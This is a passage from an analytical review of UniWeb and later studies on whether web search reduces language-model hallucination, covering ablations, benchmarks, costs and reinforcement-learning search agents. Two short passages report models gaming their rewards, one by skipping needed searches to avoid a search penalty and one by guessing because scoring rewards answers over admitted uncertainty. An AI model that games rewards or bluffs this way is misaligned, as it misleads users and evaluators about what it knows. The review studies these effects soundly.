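Every change lowered every score. The paper's best evidence for searching selectively comes from removing self-evaluation, UniWeb's test of its own confidence. Without it, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 75.34 to 67.44, below the 72.56 that T5 achieved with no retrieval. This version also did worse than T5 on PIQA and αNLI. One would expect this if irrelevant pages were misleading the model on questions it could have answered alone.

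However, UniWeb uses self-evaluation both to decide when to search and to choose passages, and it isn't clear exactly what the researchers removed. If they removed it from both steps, the drop might come mostly from poor filtering, and a system that always searched but filtered well might do just as well as UniWeb. The paper also doesn't include a version of UniWeb that never searches. Such a version might score close to 75 on CommonsenseQA, which would mean that the main benefit of self-evaluation there is to keep web results from interfering with the model's answers.

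The two rows with a different source also use a different search method, BM25 instead of Google. On PIQA, switching from the web and Google to CCNet, a free archive, and BM25, an old search method, lowered the score by only 0.32 points.

Continual knowledge learning trains the model to fill in masked names. Removing it lowered the score on CommonsenseQA by 8.64 points but on zsRE by only 2.72, which is puzzling because answers to zsRE are often names and answers to CommonsenseQA rarely are. Filling in names may help more generally, perhaps by getting the model used to web text, or the scores may vary a lot from one training run to the next. Repeating each run a few times would show which, but Li and colleagues report a single figure for each version.

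### Questions about the week's news

UniWeb was built mainly to answer questions that a frozen model can't, but most of the 16 tasks don't test this. Li and colleagues therefore tested it on RealTime QA, a weekly set of about 30 multiple-choice questions from news websites. On the set for 11 to 17 December 2022, UniWeb got 66.7 percent right, compared with 63.3 percent for RAG with Google, 56.7 percent for GPT-3 without search, 40.0 percent for T5, and 10.0 percent for RAG with an old copy of Wikipedia.

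All of these percentages fit a set of 30 questions, of which UniWeb would have answered 20 correctly and RAG with Google 19. UniWeb's lead of 3.3 points would then be a single question. For a sample of that size, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a method suited to small samples, puts UniWeb's score between roughly 49 and 81 percent. That range includes the scores of both RAG with Google and GPT-3.

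In a harder version, "none of the above" replaced one option in each question. UniWeb got 17 right, compared with 15 for RAG with Google, 10 for T5 and 7 for GPT-3. UniWeb's lead over RAG with Google is still only two questions, but GPT-3's drop from 17 to 7 suggests that its earlier answers were often plausible guesses.

The experiment shows convincingly that live search matters for news. RAG answered 19 of the original 30 questions correctly with Google and 3 with old Wikipedia pages, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether UniWeb's own methods improve on simply giving a model Google's results.

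The timing of the searches also matters. The question about third place at the 2022 World Cup dates from before the match, but UniWeb used a page reporting that Croatia had won it. Li and colleagues do not say whether the other systems searched at the same time, and a system that searched later would have had more articles to use.

### What the researchers did not measure

Because Li and colleagues do not report how often UniWeb searched, nobody can tell how many searches its self-evaluation saved.

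The scores do not measure hallucination either, since a true answer can differ from the reference. One CommonsenseQA question asks what people typically do while playing guitar, and the options include "singing" and "making music". The reference answer is "singing", so a model that chose "making music" would lose the point without saying anything false. In ELI5, a long explanation can share many words with the reference and still contain a false claim. A higher score on short factual questions usually means fewer false answers, but none of UniWeb's competitors could earn credit for admitting it didn't know.

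The researchers did not test UniWeb on pages they knew to be false. They could have added such pages to the search results and counted how many correct answers changed.

### Repeating the experiments

Google's results change over time, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and this could alter the scores by as much as the effects they report. In *Atlas*, replacing one copy of Wikipedia with a copy three years newer changed the Natural Questions score by 4.4 points, about the same as UniWeb's lead over FiD in Li and colleagues' table.

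Li and colleagues promised to release the web addresses from their searches after peer review, which had ended by July 2023. Anyone rebuilding UniWeb would need those addresses and saved copies of the pages to give the model the same evidence.

UniWeb searched the web through Google's Custom Search API, which lets programs send queries. According to Google's *Custom Search JSON API* page, the service is closed to new customers and will shut down on 1 January 2027, after which new searches by the original method will be impossible. Until then, existing customers get 100 free queries a day and pay $5 for each further 1,000, up to 10,000 a day. The test and development sets behind UniWeb's main scores contain about 58,000 inputs, so searching for every one would cost about $290 and take six days. Searching for all 6.5 million training examples would cost about $33,000 and take nearly two years.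 If similar limits applied in 2023, Li and colleagues probably used Google for only a small part of the training data.

Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* announcement directs these customers to Vertex AI Search, a paid service that covers up to 50 websites. That might be enough for the eight Wikipedia tasks, but not for the others. According to heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers*, customers who need the whole web have to ask about a separate service, for which Google has published no prices.

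The version that used CCNet instead of Google is the easiest part to repeat. With the public BM25 index for that archive, another group could retrieve the same passages and compare its results with the five published scores. It could also add the missing version that never searches, and train each version several times to see how much the scores vary.

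## How far web search reduces hallucination

Searching reduces hallucination only if the model searches when it needs to and then gives answers that the pages it finds support. The UniWeb paper measured neither directly, but later studies did, mostly with much larger models.

### Can a model tell when it needs to search?

The broadest comparison is *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* by Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025). They tested 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve: 27 measures of uncertainty and eight more elaborate systems. All used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 20 times as many parameters as UniWeb, and searched Wikipedia with BM25. They took 500 questions from each of six datasets and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table shows the results, in percent, for one of the better simple rules, based on the highest entropy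 of any token in the answer.

| Dataset | Never retrieving | Always retrieving | Entropy rule | Retrievals per question with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 0.22 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 0.99 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 0.95 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

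The TriviaQA results best support UniWeb's design. Retrieving for every question made the answers slightly worse, while the entropy rule scored highest and skipped 78 percent of the searches. The standard deviation of these scores is about 2 points, so the gain in accuracy, unlike the drop in searches, could be due to chance. On HotpotQA, the rule retrieved for nearly every question and beat constant retrieval by 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500.

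Unlike UniWeb's entropy test, this rule needs only one answer, and it largely avoids the problems of summing or averaging over tokens because it uses only the least certain one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained small classifiers on examples from each dataset to decide from the entropy whether to retrieve, rather than using one fixed threshold. They reported results for the best classifier, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. When they applied a classifier to a dataset it hadn't been trained on, accuracy usually fell by less than 4 percent, but the system tended to retrieve more often.

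The study also measured overconfidence, which occurs when a method wrongly classifies the model as knowing an answer. On TriviaQA, the model got 36.4 percent of the questions wrong without searching, but the rule triggered a search for only 22 percent. For at least 14 percent of all questions, then, it must have skipped the search even though the model's own answer was wrong. The rule was underconfident on HotpotQA, searching almost every time although the model could answer 28.6 percent of the questions alone. Most of the eight elaborate systems were more overconfident or more underconfident than the rule.

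Entropy contains some information about what the model knows. In pairs of one wrong and one right answer from the model, the wrong answer had the higher maximum entropy 62 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is enough to save searches on easy questions, but not to catch errors reliably.

For questions that combine several facts, what the system searches for next seems to matter more. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DRAGIN, which writes new queries as it works, scored 45.6 percent with about three searches per question, compared with 37.4 percent for always searching once.

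### Learning to search

In 2025 and 2026, researchers often used reinforcement learning to train models to decide when to search and what to search for. The model attempts a question many times, and in each attempt it can write a query, read the results, reason about them and search again. A program compares each final answer with a reference answer. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to label which questions need a search or write example queries.

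Search-R1 is a well-known system of this kind. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It gave exactly the right answer to 39.4 percent of questions, compared with 27.6 percent for the same base model after reinforcement learning without search. But Search-R1 searched for every question, including more than a quarter that it could have answered without searching.

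This follows from the reward, which depends only on the final answer, so an unnecessary search does not lower it. *SAAS* (2026) describes the same pattern developing during training, where search quickly became the default and a measure of redundant searching within questions rose to about 50 percent. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each search did not reliably solve the problem. Lin and colleagues point out that a model can get a higher reward under such a penalty by avoiding searches it needs.

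Their own system, AdaSearch, learns the two skills separately. In the first stage, the model practises answering each training question both from its parameters and with a search engine, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers then sample several answers from the model without search. If the share of correct answers reaches a threshold, they label the question as one the model can answer alone. In the second stage, the model learns to predict these labels after reasoning about the question. Lin and colleagues report far fewer unnecessary searches than Search-R1, with a small loss of accuracy.

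Unlike entropy, AdaSearch's training labels can identify confident mistakes. If a model wrongly answered "The Walking Dead" in every sample, AdaSearch would label the question as needing a search because none of the answers was correct. The model still has to apply what it has learned to new questions, and it can't learn from old labels that a fact changed last week.

Li also co-wrote *ManuSearch* (2025), which divides multi-step search among three language-model agents: one plans the solution, one searches the web and one reads the pages. The planner can break a question into simpler ones, which the UniWeb paper had suggested but not tested. The agent that reads the pages takes the place of UniWeb's filter.

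In one configuration, changing only the model that reads web pages raised the score on FRAMES, a set of questions that need several sources, from 55 to 63 percent. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the best configuration in the same comparison completed 59 percent of the easiest tasks but 25 percent of the hardest.

### Li's later studies of hallucination

Li later tested web search with Chen and other colleagues in *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), this time counting false statements. They built a benchmark of 8,770 questions in biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. They sent each question word for word to Bing and gave the model short extracts from the top two results, because adding more usually introduced noise and increased hallucination. GPT-4 divided each response into factual statements and judged each one true, false or unknown. Only false statements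 counted as hallucinations. On a sample of responses, GPT-4's judgments matched those of human checkers 91.5 to 94.7 percent of the time, depending on the subject.

The table gives some of the results, in percent, without and with retrieval.

| Model and subject | Responses containing a false statement | Average share of statements that were false |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biomedicine | 48.75 → 23.98 | 14.03 → 12.18 |
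| ChatGPT, finance | 46.84 → 38.85 | 13.55 → 15.25 |
| Llama 2 7B, biomedicine | 69.12 → 45.13 | 26.69 → 14.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 69.41 → 63.92 | 24.59 → 21.25 |

Retrieval reduced the share of responses with an error for all five models the researchers tested and in all five subjects. It did not consistently reduce the average share of false statements in a response. In biomedicine, search halved the share of ChatGPT responses that contained an error, but the average share of false statements hardly changed, so in responses with at least one error, the false share rose from about 29 to 51 percent. This is probably because ChatGPT wrote shorter answers when it had search results, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake but made each mistake a larger part of the answer. In finance, the average share of false statements rose.

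Llama 2 improved more in biomedicine on both measures. Li and colleagues concluded that smaller models benefit more because they store less knowledge, which fits UniWeb's size. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related task, in which models look for false statements in a text and correct them. Web search helped throughout and helped weaker models most, although some of them still did worse with search than the best models did without it.

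In the 2024 experiment, the researchers chose questions on which ChatGPT gave dissimilar answers, which are the ones UniWeb would search for anyway. The results are therefore little evidence of whether searching worsens answers that a model already gives with high confidence. GPT-4 also judged the statements from its own knowledge, so it could have marked a recent fact from Bing as false or unknown.

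In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng argue that reinforcement learning which rewards only the final answer makes models hallucinate more, because a model can reach a right answer through false steps. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0 percent of questions truthfully on the TruthfulQA benchmark, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model developed from the same base, answered 45.2 percent truthfully. They also show that a model which always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so this kind of training gives it no signal to change. UniWeb's confident mistakes can persist in a similar way, because it searches the web only when it is unsure.

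One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. A separate program compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and follows four sentences, of which two are supported, one is neutral and one is contradicted, the total reward is 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4, or 1.25. Training also discourages the contradicted sentence itself, even when the final answer is right.

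Using 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, this method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA from 38.2 to 58.4 percent. On HaluEval-QA, where the model chooses between two answers, the score rose from 48.0 to 83.0 percent. The second gain is harder to interpret because some reasoning models in the same comparison scored below 15 percent, though guessing should score about 50. This suggests that many of their responses were unusable rather than mistaken, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the right format.

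Other researchers dispute the claim that reasoning models hallucinate more. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models generally hallucinated less after full training, with supervised examples first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The training recipe seems to matter more than whether a model reasons. For systems that search, the useful part of Li and Ng's work is the reward for supported statements, since Search-R1 and AdaSearch reward only the final answer. But their method would also reward false statements if the evidence for them were false.

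### The case for search

For short factual questions, search now works very well. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3 percent of that benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room left to improve.

Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test with 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each question opens a three-turn conversation in which the model has to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge finds the source, reads its full text and checks whether it supports the claim. For programming, the judge instead looks for packages and functions that don't exist. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of whole responses that failed.

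| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the failure rate of a strong model, which is the best evidence that it still helps long after UniWeb. Newer models have replaced both models, but the comparison changed nothing except search. Search helped most where answers depend on particular documents, and it made results slightly worse in two of the eight comparisons.

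The remaining 30 percent can include true claims, because a claim fails whenever its citation doesn't support it. This test is especially hard for a model without search, which has to cite sources from memory. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. For GPT-5.2, unsupported content fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to the models' inability to open PDF files, in which case better tools would help. The judge also makes mistakes, and agreed with human checkers on 87.9 percent of decisions about content.

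### When the pages don't contain the answer

Search can make a model too willing to answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions when it had no retrieved text, but only 52 percent when it did. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Some of that fall is desirable, because many of the retrieved texts contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

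When the text was insufficient, the leading models still answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of cases, sometimes because they already knew the answer and sometimes because the text supplied a missing step. Refusing to answer in all such cases would therefore be a poor solution. Joren and colleagues instead combined the model's confidence with a second model's judgment of whether the text was sufficient, and had the model decline to answer when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 percent. UniWeb checks only the model's confidence, not whether the text is sufficient.

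Sufficient text can also be false, because Joren and colleagues define a page as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The wikiHow page on tic-tac-toe would count as sufficient, and so would the outdated medical documents that misled GPT-5.5. However, the definition treats contradictory text as insufficient if nothing in it resolves the contradiction. A system that reads several sources could use this to catch a false page, unless all the sources repeat the same error.

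The web is sometimes the wrong place to check whether something exists. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) tested whether AI agents recommended real "skills" (add-ons for agents). With search on, 49.4 percent of the distinct names that Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced did not belong to a real skill, compared with 6.5 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. A web search can show that people use a phrase, but not that it is the name of a skill. Checking each name against a list of available skills would be more reliable.

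### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model may also guess because its developers trained and tested it in ways that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Search doesn't remove this incentive to guess when it finds nothing useful. The exact-match scores in the UniWeb paper and the rewards used to train Search-R1 and AdaSearch also favor guessing over admitting uncertainty.

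This is an objection to the scoring rather than to search, and Kalai and colleagues propose a way to fix it. The instructions would state a confidence level t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would score −3 on average and the model should decline. With t at 0, the rule is the same as ordinary scoring.

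The calculation is sound, but it shows only what a model should do under the new scoring, not whether training on that scoring would work. The model would still need a good estimate of p, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results show how rough such estimates can be. Fan and colleagues found a related difficulty when they asked models short questions about obscure artworks and research papers. The models often declined to answer when the researchers had invented the item, but tended to guess when it was real and little known. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen traces of a real item, enough to make a guess seem worthwhile. A search is most useful for questions about such real but obscure items, if the model runs one.
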